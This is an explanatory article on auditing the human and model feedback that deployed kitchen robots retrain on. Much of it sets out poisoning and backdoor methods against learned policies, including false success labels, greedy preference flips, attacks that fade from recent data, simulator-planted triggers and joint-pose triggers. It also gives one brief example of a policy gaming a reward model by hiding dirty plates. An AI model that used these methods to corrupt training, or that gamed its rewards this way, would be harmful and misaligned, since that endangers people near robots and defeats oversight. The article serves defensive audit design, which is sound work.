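# Auditing the feedback that deployed robots learn from

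## How deployed robots learn from feedback, and where an audit fits

Robots that learn from data have mostly learned by imitation. A person drives the arm by remote control, and a neural network learns to copy the movements. Several developers now also train the network on data collected after the robots are deployed. The robots attempt their tasks, people or other models judge the attempts, and operators sometimes take over. The developer then retrains the network on this record and redeploys it. The judgments and takeovers are feedback, and they can be wrong. A feedback audit checks, before each of these updates, whether the feedback is trustworthy enough to learn from.

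There is no established method called "feedback auditing". Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give it one short paragraph in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, a survey of attacks on robots that plan with a learned model of the world. They advise developers to treat feedback from execution as untrusted until it has been validated, and note that the field has no reusable test setups for threats at the feedback stage. An auditor has to assemble a method from research on data provenance, the reliability of human labellers, the errors of learned reward models, the influence of single training examples and the staged release of software.

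The example here is a hypothetical company that has placed 200 kitchen robots in private homes. Together the robots return 10,000 feedback items a week, or 50 per robot. A feedback item is one piece of evidence used for learning, such as a success label or a correction, plus the recording it refers to. At two minutes an item, people would need about 333 hours a week to review everything, which is more than eight full-time jobs, so the company has to choose which items to review.

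### The basic terms

The policy is the learned rule that turns what the robot observes into actions. In the invented fleet, the policy receives camera images, joint positions and an instruction such as "put the mug on the rack", and produces the next short stretch of arm movement. Roboticists call a large neural network that does this a vision-language-action model, or VLA.

People can teach a policy in several ways. A demonstration is a complete recording of a person doing the task, for example by steering the robot's gripper to the mug and then to the rack. A correction, or intervention, covers only part of an attempt. For example, when the robot is about to knock a glass off the counter, an operator takes over, moves the arm clear and hands control back. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık objects to methods that count every intervention as the same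 fixed penalty, because they discard how the person corrected the robot and what the person wanted.

Preferences are easier for people to give. Someone watches two recordings of a robot loading the rack and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a common way to interpret these choices, assigns each recording a hidden score. The probability of choosing recording A over recording B is exp(score A) / (exp(score A) + exp(score B)). If the scores differ by two points, people should pick the better recording about 88% of the time. The model therefore allows for mistakes, but it has no term for a person who picks the worse recording on purpose.

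Learning from outcomes needs some arithmetic. A reward is a number that the training program attaches to each moment of an attempt. Suppose the program charges one point for every time step and nothing for a successful finish. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end, so a robot that will have the mug on the rack in 40 steps has a return of −40. A value function is a learned model that predicts the return from what the robot observes now. The advantage of an action measures how much better things went than the value function predicted:

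advantage = rewards during the action + value afterwards − value before

Suppose the value is −40 as the gripper approaches the mug. The robot takes ten steps to grip it firmly, and the value afterwards is −25. The advantage is −10 − 25 + 40 = +5, so the robot is five steps ahead of expectation. If it had caught the mug by the rim and left it tilting, with a value of −70, the advantage would have been −40.

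Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), a robotics company's announcement of a new model, gives an example of how a value function can trace a failure to an earlier mistake. A robot picks up the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee in an espresso machine, at a bad angle and later struggles to insert it. The output of a good value function drops at the grasp, so the grasp is identified as the mistake rather than the insertion.

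### One pipeline, step by step

The model in that announcement was trained with RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies", where RL is reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) describe the method in full in *π*0.6*. They first train a policy and a value function on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations across many tasks and robots. For each target task, they then tune the policy on demonstrations of that task before the loop begins.

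1. Robots run the current policy. In some attempts nobody interferes. In others an expert watches and takes over when the robot goes wrong.
2. People label each attempt a success or a failure, and the label fixes the rewards: −1 for every step before the end, then 0 for success or a large penalty for failure.
3. The developer retrains the value function on everything collected for the task so far. It predicts a spread of probability over 201 possible levels of return, from which the program takes an average.
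4. The program computes the advantage of each stretch of action and compares it with a threshold for the task. Actions above the threshold get a positive mark, the others a negative one.
5. The developer retrains the policy on all the data, good and bad, with the mark as an extra line of text in the input. The network thus learns what both kinds of action look like.
6. The new policy goes to the robots with that line of text fixed at "positive", which steers it toward the kind of action that training marked as better.

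A round takes about 200 hours of computing on an H100, a data-centre chip, but can take anywhere from 20 to 520. The first round often brings most of the possible gain in success rate, though on box assembly the second round doubled throughput, the number of successful completions per hour.

The results are good by the standards of the field. Amin and colleagues had the robot make espresso drinks for 13 hours, though the company's announcement gives the times as 5:30am to 11:30pm, or 18 hours, and neither text explains the difference. Training on the robots' own experience more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate on espresso and on a varied laundry task. Success rates passed 90% on every task except the varied laundry.

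A smaller experiment is more informative for an audit. The team set a strict T-shirt task, in which the collar had to end up centred and facing upward, and laid the shirts out so that the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the success rate reached 97%, with no corrections from operators. Outcome labels on those 1,200 attempts were enough to remove a specific habit from a large model. Wrong labels would probably have a comparable effect, though the experiment did not test them.

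### What the pipeline takes on trust

A one-bit outcome label affects the value function's training target at every step of an attempt. With n steps to go, the return is −n if the attempt succeeds and −n minus a penalty if it fails. Labeling a failed attempt a success therefore raises the target at every step by the whole penalty, which Amin and colleagues made large so that failures would score low.

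Amin and colleagues trust operators' corrections even more, and mark every action in a saved correction as positive, whatever its estimated advantage. This follows an older method called DAgger, in which an expert supplies the right action for situations the robot has got itself into, and that action is treated as correct. The team could have used the value function to judge corrections too, but chose not to. They acknowledge that operators cannot guarantee the best behaviour overall, and that taking over in the middle of an attempt can itself disrupt it. They think corrections are good for fixing large mistakes and getting a robot unstuck, while the robot's own attempts should teach the rest.

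Corrections skip step 4, the only step in the loop where the program compares an action with its consequences. Step 6 then steers the robot toward behaviour with a positive mark, so the policy is trained to reproduce the corrector's habits, including bad ones. If an operator in the invented fleet takes over to rescue a knife and sets it in the rack blade up, the policy is trained to set knives blade up. Trusting corrections without this check is reasonable when the correctors are a few experts on the developer's own staff, but harder to defend when they are a large pool of contractors or the customers themselves.

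Other systems reward corrections by their results. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy on 16 two-armed robots, storing corrections as ordinary data and rewarding them by the outcome of the whole attempt. A clumsy correction then earns credit only if the attempt succeeds, but a false outcome label corrupts the reward for the correction and everything else in the attempt. On long tasks such as brewing tea, their method scored 0.91, compared with 0.73 for a DAgger-style method and 0.68 for plain imitation. They suggest that inconsistent human corrections held the DAgger-style method back, which is plausible, but they did not isolate that effect.

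*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a 96-robot system that needs no further corrections after an initial phase with expert help. An operator labels each attempt a success or a failure, and the system learns to imitate the actions in the successes. For each failure, the program takes the last seconds, finds the ten most similar stretches among the successes, and trains on those more often. Success at packing phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. However, a failed attempt falsely labeled a success is a likely match, because failures most resemble other failures, and the program would then train more often on the actions that went wrong.

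### Three causes of bad feedback

Poisoning means deliberately altering training data or feedback to change what a system learns. In the invented fleet, someone with a stolen operator account could mark as successful every attempt that leaves a knife with its blade up. Reward poisoning is the form of poisoning that alters the scores themselves.

Honest error is wrong feedback given without intent to mislead. For example, an operator who sees the rack only from above marks a mug as standing when it is leaning on the rim. Honest error also includes, though less clearly, an operator who clicks through the last forty labels of a shift without watching the recordings. The labels are worthless, but the operator isn't trying to influence what the robot learns.

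In reward gaming, the policy learns to get high scores without doing the task. This can happen without anyone being careless or malicious. Suppose the fleet uses a reward model, a learned model that scores attempts in place of a person, and the model gives full marks for a clear counter. The policy may then learn to push dirty plates behind the toaster, because that scores as high as washing them. The cause is an error in the reward model, which the policy only has to come across by chance.

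Honest errors, poisoning and gaming can look identical in the dataset, since each can appear as a recording of a failure labeled "success". They differ in their patterns across many items. Honest errors should cluster around a person, a camera angle or a confusing instruction. A poisoner picks items for their effect and may know how the audit works, so an attack can stay below any threshold the poisoner can guess. Gaming appears on many robots at about the same time because they share a policy, and it becomes more common with every round because every round rewards it. An audit can hold back a suspicious item without knowing the cause, but what to do next depends on the cause. For example, better instructions will not stop someone who has stolen an operator's password, and closing the account of an operator who misread a camera image removes a teacher without fixing the camera's position.

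### Why bad feedback outlasts the event

The label on a recording of a dropped mug can affect training for months after the drop. In RECAP, each round restarts the policy and the value function from their original pre-trained state, which Amin and colleagues found useful against drift. But the dataset carries over, so a false label from the first round is used again in the second and third.

False labels also affect correctly labeled attempts. The value function is trained on all the labels together and then scores all the robots' own actions, so a batch of false successes can teach it that a leaning mug is nearly as good as a standing one. It will then mark leaning mugs as positive in attempts whose own labels are correct. Someone who later inspects those attempts one by one will find nothing wrong with them.

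One policy serves the whole invented fleet, so what it learns from feedback in one kitchen changes how the robots behave in all 200. Liu and colleagues write that deployment across a fleet turns a compromised update into a systemic risk, and that a feedback attack can persist even when the physical failure that came with it was small. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a similar sequence for robots that keep a memory of past experience, in which corrupted memory leads to an unsafe policy update and then to repeated unsafe behaviour. Both works are surveys, and these passages classify risks without measuring them.

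The effect of a bad feedback item is hardest to undo once the changed policy has collected the next batch of data. If the policy has learned to lean mugs on the rim, the following week's recordings will show many leaning mugs, and overworked labellers will approve some of them. By then, deleting the original item no longer removes its effect.

One false label among thousands may have no measurable effect, however long it persists. The 96-robot system keeps only a rolling window of successes for training, so old mistakes eventually drop out. RECAP restarts from a clean checkpoint, so the developer can undo the effect of bad items by removing them, along with any later data they tainted, and running an ordinary round of training. A system that keeps updating the same network cannot do this as easily unless it has saved earlier versions.

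### Where a check can sit, and what it can decide

RECAP works in batches, so there is a pause between collecting the data and changing the policy. An audit can take place at four points during that pause.

| Point in the pipeline | Evidence available | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The robot uploads an item | Who produced it, on which device and when; the robot's own log of grip and movement | Whether the label is right, if the log is silent on it |
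| Labels are in, the item has not joined the dataset | Agreement between label, recording and a second opinion | The item's effect on the policy |
| The value function is retrained, the policy is not | Attempts whose label clashes with the predicted value; corrections with a strongly negative advantage | Errors that the value function has already absorbed |
| The policy is retrained, the robots do not have it yet | The new policy's behaviour on tests with known answers | Which items caused a change |

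Faster systems leave less time between these points. Wang and colleagues send a new policy to their robots every 50 training steps, and *SOP* (2026) describes a system that runs RECAP continuously and streams each new policy to every robot. People can't meet to review updates this frequent, so programs have to do most of the checking as items arrive, and the test before release has to be automatic if it is to happen at all. The 96-robot system has a natural place for such checks, because an attempt leaves the robot's site only after an operator has labelled it. In the phone-packing task, each robot sends an attempt about every four minutes, so the checks would have to handle about 24 attempts a minute.

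A check at any of the first three points can end in one of four verdicts.

Accepting an item means using it in training unchanged. Giving it less weight reduces its influence on training, for instance by sampling it less often. A gentler option for a correction in RECAP is to remove its automatic positive mark and let the estimated advantage decide, which Amin and colleagues considered but did not adopt. Quarantining an item keeps it out of training until further evidence, such as a second labeller's opinion or a repeat of the attempt, settles whether to use it. Rejecting an item keeps it out permanently, but the company should still store it, since forty rejections from one account are evidence about the account. A rejected "success" should not be relabelled a "failure" without separate evidence for the new label.

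RECAP already sorts actions into better and worse and learns from both, but the sorting depends on correct labels, so the labels still need auditing. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to score robot behaviour, observes that the same score can be used to select data or to condition a policy, but that only selection requires committing to the score before training begins. A policy can still learn from an action marked as worse, but it learns nothing from a rejected one, so an audit that rejects too much deprives the policy of the unusual and difficult cases it most needs.

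*Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) tested an audit on a real robot arm. A reward model rated recorded attempts at simple tasks, such as pushing a block over a line, and a separate audit could veto its choice. In one case, the higher-rated attempt cleared the required advantage margin but failed the audit, so the system kept the original attempt. Both attempts completed the task, but the higher-rated one hit an obstacle. Over 60 such selections, the share of chosen attempts that completed the task rose from 75% to 78% (two more attempts), and the share that did so cleanly, with no collisions or needless recoveries, rose from 58% to 70% (seven more). Most of the gain was in clean completions, which a plain success label doesn't distinguish from other completions. The numbers are small, and the test measured only which recordings the system picked, without training a policy on them.

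It is becoming less obvious who should run these checks. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service from Physical Intelligence, the company behind RECAP, that opened in a test version in October 2026. Other firms use it to upload their own robots' data and tune Physical Intelligence's models on computers that the company manages. The firm that uploads the data knows its operators and can inspect its kitchens, but the firm that trains the model controls the retraining. An audit needs both, and a contract could easily make neither firm responsible for it.

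Suppose that, of the invented fleet's 10,000 feedback items in a week, the audit accepts 9,400, gives less weight to 350, quarantines 200 and rejects 50. At ten minutes each, the quarantined items take about 33 hours to resolve, or one person's working week. If an overly sensitive setting quarantines 2,000 items a week, the same person falls further behind every week, and the company will eventually start accepting items without proper review.

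## How altered rewards change what a robot learns

An attacker who alters some of the rewards in a pipeline like RECAP can change what the robot learns without touching the robot or its software. Computer scientists have studied this attack, called reward poisoning, mostly in small simulated worlds, where they can measure how much tampering it takes to change a policy.

### The attacker's problem

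Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, state the problem in a form that later papers also use. At each step the learner is in some state, takes an action and should receive a reward r from the environment. The attacker intercepts the reward and replaces it with r + δ, aiming to make the learner adopt a target policy with as little effort as possible. The target policy may specify what the robot does in only a few states (for example, reaching past the person's hand at the sink) and leave the rest of its behaviour alone.

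Papers measure an attacker's effort differently, so an attack that takes little effort by one measure may take a lot by another. Zhang and colleagues cap the size of each alteration δ at a limit Δ and count the steps in which the learner has not yet adopted the target policy. Other papers count the altered rewards or add up the sizes of all the alterations.

The learner in their analysis uses Q-learning, which keeps a table with one entry, Q, for every combination of state and action. Each entry estimates the total reward that will follow. Later rewards count for less, because each further step multiplies a reward's weight by a number γ below 1, such as 0.9. The program updates one entry after every step.

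new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (r + δ + γ × highest Q in the next state)

Here α sets how fast the table changes. The alteration δ directly changes the entry for one state and action. The last term then spreads the change to entries for the states that lead to that state, because those entries depend on the highest Q in the next state.

This limits what an attacker can do. If no alteration exceeds Δ, the total effect on any entry is at most Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9, that is ten times Δ. Suppose that in every state the best action leads its nearest rival by at least g. The attacker can lower the best action's value by at most Δ/(1 − γ) and raise the rival's by the same amount, so the learner still learns the right policy if Δ is below (1 − γ)g/2. Zhang and colleagues also prove that an attack can succeed whenever Δ is above (1 + γ)g/2, where g is now the largest gap that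 the attacker has to overcome.

They calculated both limits for a corridor of five positions, with a reward of 1 at the right-hand end and a penalty of 0.1 for each move. Under the target policy, a learner at the far left would walk into the wall instead of toward the reward. The gap to overcome was about 0.14. No attack could work with Δ below 0.0069, and some attack was certain to work with Δ above 0.132. The theory doesn't establish whether attacks can work between those values, but theirs also succeeded at 0.1.

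Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest designing rewards so that good and bad actions score very differently. This helps only if the attacker's limit stays fixed when the rewards grow, which it would not in RECAP. Raising the failure penalty there would widen the gap between good and bad attempts, but it would also increase the damage from each false label.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The attacker in that analysis knows how the environment works, which algorithm the learner uses and what is in the learner's table at every moment. A fixed attack ignores the table and always adds the same δ to the reward for a given action in a given state, as if the reward function had been replaced with a false one before training began. In an adaptive attack, δ also depends on the current contents of the table.

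An adaptive attack is faster than a fixed one because a fixed attack has no effect on a state until the learner reaches it. A learner that explores by making occasional random moves may take very long to reach a remote state, and in bad cases this time grows exponentially with the number of states. An adaptive attacker can use temporary rewards to draw the learner to the right state, change its preference there and then move on to the next.

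Over 100,000 steps in the corridor, the learner spent about 9,430 steps off the target policy under the fixed attack and about 30 under the adaptive one. This comparison favors the adaptive attack, which could alter each reward by up to 1, against 0.2 for the fixed attack. Zhang and colleagues also gave both kinds of attack the same generous limit, on corridors of 3 to 12 positions. The number of steps off the target policy then grew exponentially with the length of the corridor under the fixed attack, but only in proportion to it under the adaptive attacks. With a tight limit of 0.1, the adaptive attacks lost their advantage because they could not change the rewards enough to lure the learner anywhere.

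An attacker has fewer chances to adapt to a fleet that retrains in rounds than to a table that changes at every step. But a contractor who labels recordings for the invented fleet sees how the robots behave after each release and can choose the next false labels accordingly. Adaptive tampering may be easier to notice in one respect, because the same action in the same situation earns different rewards in different weeks. An auditor could check for this by comparing labels on near-identical recordings, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

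Later attacks work without most of the knowledge that earlier ones needed. Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made neural-network learners adopt policies chosen by the attacker, without knowing the environment's dynamics or the learning algorithm. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, altered both rewards and the results of actions, and estimated from samples what earlier attackers had to know in advance. Keeping the training algorithm secret is therefore weak protection.

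A fleet's stored dataset may be an easier target than a live stream of rewards because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the attacker has all the data at once. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes an attack on stored data that makes good strategies look poor and poor ones look good. The survey also covers attacks that change the timing of rewards, which slowed learning considerably even when the system verified its timestamps.

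### A small share of very large changes

Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the study of reward poisoning from tabular learning to simulated robots, including Hopper, a single leg that learns to hop forward. The attacker saw each state, action and reward as it occurred, but did not know the physics or the learning algorithm. In the more effective of their two attacks on Hopper, the attacker penalised a randomly chosen kind of action in each state. The learner learned to avoid those actions, including some that it needed for hopping.

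Training ran for 600,000 steps with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous movement. Without an attack, the best policy scored about 3,500. The table compares the penalties with alterations made at random moments.

| Share of steps altered | Score, random moments | Score, penalised actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,580 | 3,443 |
| 0.5% | 3,524 | 2,845 |
| 1% | 3,482 | 159 |
| 2% | 3,021 | 23 |

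At 1%, the attacker altered at most 6,000 rewards and Hopper effectively stopped learning to hop. Altering the same number of rewards at random moments did almost nothing. Reversing the sign of every reward until the limit was reached was also weak, with a score of 3,157. Xu and colleagues warn that a learner tested only against such crude attacks can look much safer than it is. Their own attacks sometimes failed too, for example against one algorithm learning to land a simulated spacecraft.

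The tampering was less subtle than the 1% figure suggests. Each alteration changed a reward by 25, while the average reward per step in Hopper varies over a range of only about 4. Xu and colleagues chose large values because small ones might not affect learning. A simple check for rewards outside the normal range would probably have caught most of the alterations. The same check would not work for success labels, because a false "success" looks the same as a true one.

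### Attacks that fade from the record

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, show how an attacker can steer a learner to a target policy while altering little over a long period. The attacker alters only what follows actions outside that policy. As the learner settles on the target policy, it tries those actions less often, so the attacker has less to alter. An attacker who also changed the feedback on the target behaviour would have to keep doing so indefinitely. The difference appeared in their simulations, though the simulated environments had only four and nine states.

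The false items an auditor needs to find may therefore be old. If an attacker has made waiting look worse than reaching past a person's hand, the robot stops waiting. The new recordings then show only reaching and are correctly labeled, so an auditor who checks only the latest batch finds nothing false. The items that caused the change are in the data carried over from earlier rounds.

Some target policies resist this kind of attack. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, give an exact test for environments in which rewards and the results of actions depend linearly on a set of features, meaning numbers that describe the situation and the action. The test is an optimisation problem that standard software can solve. It looks for altered rewards that meet three conditions:

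- The rewards for the target actions stay as they are.
- In every state that the target policy visits, the target action leads every alternative by some margin ε.
- The altered rewards stay within a size limit.

If the largest possible ε is above zero, an attacker can impose the target policy with total tampering that grows more slowly than the number of training attempts. Otherwise, the tampering needed grows in proportion to the number of attempts, even when the learner has no special defences.

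An attacker who alters a robot's rewards cannot always make it learn the behavior they want. Suppose a kitchen robot chooses between slow, medium and fast movements, and estimates the value of each as a straight-line function of speed, so that its estimate for medium always lies halfway between the other two. No change to the rewards can make it rate medium above both slow and fast, although an attacker might well make it prefer fast.

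Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on three simulated control tasks, after training a model to represent each task in linear form. The attacker wanted HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, to run backwards, a pendulum to hold still at 90 degrees instead of balancing upright, and a car to climb the hill opposite the one it should climb. For each task, they collected 100 versions that tested as vulnerable and 100 that tested as robust. Attacks succeeded in 97–100% of the vulnerable versions and failed in 88–95% of the robust ones, depending on the task and the measure of success.

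These are good predictions, but they apply to the learned representation, and the team says its guarantee may not hold for the original task. Training the representation is partly random, so the same task could come out vulnerable in one run and robust in another. A VLA's representation can change whenever the developer retrains the model, so an auditor would probably have to repeat such a test for every release. Simulated runners and pendulums are also far simpler than a kitchen robot.

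### Why an overall contamination rate misleads

Suppose that a robot in the invented fleet finds a person's hand between the mug and the rack. It can wait for the hand to move, or reach past it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Honest feedback gives waiting an average of 0.8 and reaching an average of 0.5, so the robot learns to wait. An attacker now replaces a share e of the items for each action, choosing items that are average for that action, and enters 0 for waiting and 1 for reaching. The averages become:

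waiting: 0.8 × (1 − e) = 0.8 − 0.8e

reaching: 0.5 × (1 − e) + 1 × e = 0.5 + 0.5e

Reaching is better when 0.5 + 0.5e is greater than 0.8 − 0.8e, which simplifies to 1.3e greater than 0.3, or e above about 23%.

The number of items in a 23% share depends on how common the situation is. If the dataset holds 1,000 items for each action, the attacker has to replace 231 of each, or 462 in all. If it holds only ten of each, replacing three of each is enough. Those six items are 0.06% of the 10,000 that the invented fleet returns in a week. An auditor who measured only the overall rate could report that more than 99.9% of the week's feedback was sound, while the robots learned to reach past people's hands.

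The attacker needs fewer false labels if they choose the items carefully. Suppose each attempt is labelled only as a success or a failure, and eight of the ten waits and five of the ten reaches are successes. If the attacker relabels two successful waits as failures and two failed reaches as successes, these four false labels put reaching ahead by seven successes to six.

Small samples can also rank actions wrongly when every label is correct. If waiting succeeds 80% of the time and reaching succeeds 50% of the time, ten labels for each action will still put reaching ahead in about 4% of cases. A reversed ranking in a rare situation is therefore a reason to collect more evidence, not proof that someone tampered with the labels.

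The 23% threshold is specific to this example and would not carry over to a real VLA, because a neural network does not keep a separate average for each situation. Clean items from similar situations, such as a cat on the counter, may pull the network back toward waiting, and some training methods limit how far any one item can move the policy. The network may also carry a false lesson into situations where nobody altered the rewards. Experiments with VLAs suggest that low overall rates of poisoning can be dangerous. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes taking control of a VLA's movements by poisoning 1% of the training data, though with false demonstrations rather than false rewards.

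An auditor should therefore count items, and suspected errors, separately for each kind of situation and action, and should review every item from rare situations in which someone could get hurt. In the invented fleet, reviewing all twenty items about the hand would take one person 40 minutes at the usual two minutes each. The hard part is deciding which recordings belong to the same situation, because an attacker's items are easy to miss if the auditor files them under "putting away mugs".

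### True records that teach false lessons

An attacker may not need access to the rewards. Someone in one of the invented kitchens could keep a hand over the rack for as long as the robot waits, and pull it away as soon as the robot reaches. Waiting would always end in a time-out, and reaching would always put the mug on the rack. The robot would learn to reach past hands even though the video, the log of the arm's movements and the success labels were all correct.

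Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study attackers who control another agent in the learner's environment. In their smallest example, the other agent chooses a or b, and the learner can choose a, choose b or do nothing. The learner's reward is 1 for matching the other agent, 0 for a mismatch and a fixed amount in between for doing nothing. Without an attack, the other agent always chooses a, so the learner's best choice is also a. The attacker wants the learner to do nothing, which requires making the other agent unpredictable. If the other agent chooses a and b equally often, the learner can expect a reward of 0.5 from trying to match it. Doing nothing is then the best choice if its reward is 0.6, but if its reward is 0.4, nothing the other agent does can make it the best choice.

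An attacker who could edit the rewards would raise the reward for doing nothing above 1. One who can act only through another agent in the scene has less power and cannot teach some target policies. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that deciding whether such an attack is possible is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in every case. These attacks are hard to detect in an audit because the dataset contains no false entries. The evidence is in the other agent's behaviour, such as a hand that moves only when the robot does.

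The attacker can also change what an action leads to. Rakhsha and colleagues found that this works most efficiently when the possible outcomes differ greatly in value, because a slightly higher chance of a very bad outcome makes the action look much worse. In the invented kitchen, someone could put a fragile glass where the arm rests while it waits. But an attacker can shift the odds only so far, and in their four-state example, changing outcomes alone stopped working once the attacker wanted the target policy to lead by more than 0.75. Changing rewards always worked when there was no limit on their size, and changing both together could require much smaller changes than either alone.

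Attackers can also target a robot's sensors. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and other machines that act in the physical world, discusses lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same failure. The log contains the same wrong distance in both cases, so an auditor cannot tell from it whether anyone intended the failure. Liu and colleagues add that whether an attack succeeds can depend on the robot's pose, the lighting and the layout of objects. An auditor who repeats a suspicious attempt under different lighting may therefore see nothing wrong.

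As part of routine maintenance, technicians often reset a robot arm's joints to a fixed starting position before a task. *State Backdoor* (2026) describes an attack that uses small changes to this position as a trigger, a cue that sets off behaviour hidden in the policy during training. When the trigger was present, the robot dropped objects or missed the bin. The attacker poisoned demonstrations, but a starting position that affects what a robot does can also affect the outcome of its attempts. An audit should therefore treat the set-up of each attempt as evidence.

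The most direct recent evidence on robots concerns the executed motion, which is what the robot does after the policy issues a command. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who trains a policy in someone else's simulator. The simulator's author cannot see or change the rewards, which the developer's own program calculates. But the author can make the simulator replace commanded motions with random ones whenever a trigger appears and the policy does not take the action the author has chosen. The random motions go badly, so the developer's program correctly gives them low rewards. The policy learns to avoid those low rewards by taking the author's chosen action when the trigger appears, and it behaves normally the rest of the time.

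With the trigger in 1% of training steps, the policies took the attacker's action in 92–99% of triggered situations across three simulated tasks, and otherwise performed about as well as clean policies. On Hopper, the simulator substituted random motions in only 0.3% of steps. Two attacks that did alter rewards succeeded between 0% and 66% of the time on the same tasks. Rathbun and colleagues had adapted both from video games, where they work well, so the gap may partly reflect the adaptation. The results therefore don't show that rewards are hard to poison in continuous control.

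The team then moved policies from simulation to physical robots. A wheeled Turtlebot that normally avoided another robot at a crossing accelerated into it when the trigger was in view. A Fetch robot carrying a ball to a table turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball. The success rates for these two tasks, 92% and 93%, were measured in simulation, and the physical runs were demonstrations. Rathbun and colleagues describe these runs as the first, to their knowledge, in which a hidden behaviour from reinforcement learning caused harmful actions on real robots. The robots did not keep learning after deployment, so the experiment shows that such behaviour can persist when a policy moves to hardware, but not how a fleet would learn it during use.

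On a deployed robot, a tampered motor controller or ordinary wear on a gripper could cause a similar mismatch between the commanded and executed motion. If the log stores only the commands, a hardware failure would look like a bad choice by the policy. Logging measured joint positions would help, provided they come from a part of the system the attacker does not control.

The attack is harder to detect in a simulator. Developers often vary simulated conditions at random so that policies can cope with the real world, and the attacker's random motions can pass for this variation. Many existing defences also compare suspicious data with clean data, which a developer with a corrupted simulator does not have. Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators, whose code developers can inspect, but acknowledge that an inspection can miss things.

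## How altered preferences, corrections and written lessons change a robot

People supply much of a fleet's feedback by comparing recordings, taking control of the arm or writing comments. False feedback does different damage in each case. A preference changes how the robot ranks movements it has already made, while a correction gives it a new movement to copy. A comment can become a written rule that the robot applies to tasks the writer never considered.

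### What one false preference does

A reward model that learns from preferences usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model. If two recordings' scores differ by g points, the odds that a person prefers the higher-scoring one are exp(g) to one. A recording's score is the sum of the rewards for its individual moments. During training, the program looks for the scores that make people's actual choices most probable. With only two recordings, the best gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of votes.

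Suppose ten labellers in the invented fleet compare a gentle way of loading glasses with a fast one, and eight prefer the gentle way. The gentle way's learned score is then higher by ln(8/2), or 1.39 points. One flipped label makes the vote seven to three and cuts the gap to 0.85. Three flips close the gap, and a fourth puts the fast way ahead. If 100 labellers had split 80 to 20, one flip would lower the gap only from 1.39 to 1.32.

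False labels also affect predictions about pairs that nobody compared. Suppose the labellers prefer the fast way to a careless one, again by eight to two. The model multiplies the odds, which are four to one each time, and predicts that 94% of people would prefer the gentle way to the careless one. After three flips between gentle and fast, that prediction falls to 80%, even though no label involving the careless recording is false. A neural network can spread the effect further because it scores all recordings with the same weights, but clean labels elsewhere can also counteract the effect.

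### How many false preferences an attacker needs

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many false preferences an attacker would have to add to a dataset to impose a target policy. It compares two training methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fits a reward model to the preferences, then trains the policy to score well on it. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the developer skips the reward model and adjusts the policy to favour the preferred behaviour, with a penalty for moving far from a reference policy.

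If there are no clean preferences, the number that is enough to poison RLHF is

λ × L² / 0.278, rounded up

Here L is the length of the weight vector that a reward model needs to rank the target policy first, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. If λ is 1 and L is 3, 33 false preferences are enough. When there is also clean data, the upper limit grows roughly in proportion to the size of the clean dataset. It also depends on what the clean data favour. If they already favour the attacker's target, the attacker needs no false preferences.

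For DPO, Nika and colleagues found a minimum that grows with the square of the distance between the target policy and the reference policy. They conclude that the further the attacker wants to move the policy, the better DPO resists compared with RLHF. However, their formula subtracts the number of clean preferences from this minimum, so with a large dataset the result can fall below zero and become uninformative. The comparison also covers only single decisions, such as one reply to one question, whereas a robot's task is a long sequence of decisions.

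The attacker in this analysis knows everything about the environment and can produce a pair of recordings that differ in any chosen way. Producing such a pair is easier with text than with a robot, where someone has to perform the movement or fake the video and the log. The team's attacks on RLHF also consist of identical copies of one comparison, which a check for duplicates would find, though a real attacker could vary them.

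A labeller in the invented fleet cannot add recordings but can mislabel the ones on the screen. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies this kind of attack on DPO. Each comparison pushes the policy's weights during training. If the model gives the preferred recording a probability p, a true label pushes toward that recording with strength 1 − p, and a flipped label pushes toward the other one with strength p. Flipping a label therefore always changes the push by (1 − p) + p = 1. At p = 0.88, for example, a push of 0.12 one way becomes a push of 0.88 the other way.

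Because each flip causes the same change throughout training, an attacker can calculate every flip's effect in advance. The attacker then has to choose flips whose combined effect leads to the target policy. Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard, but a simple method can do well by repeatedly adding the flip that best matches the effect still needed. Yang and colleagues tested this method on 50 text comparisons, with a target defined by seven flips they had chosen. It found all seven in about 0.00014 seconds. This shows that an attacker can quickly find a good set of flips when one exists, but not how often one exists.

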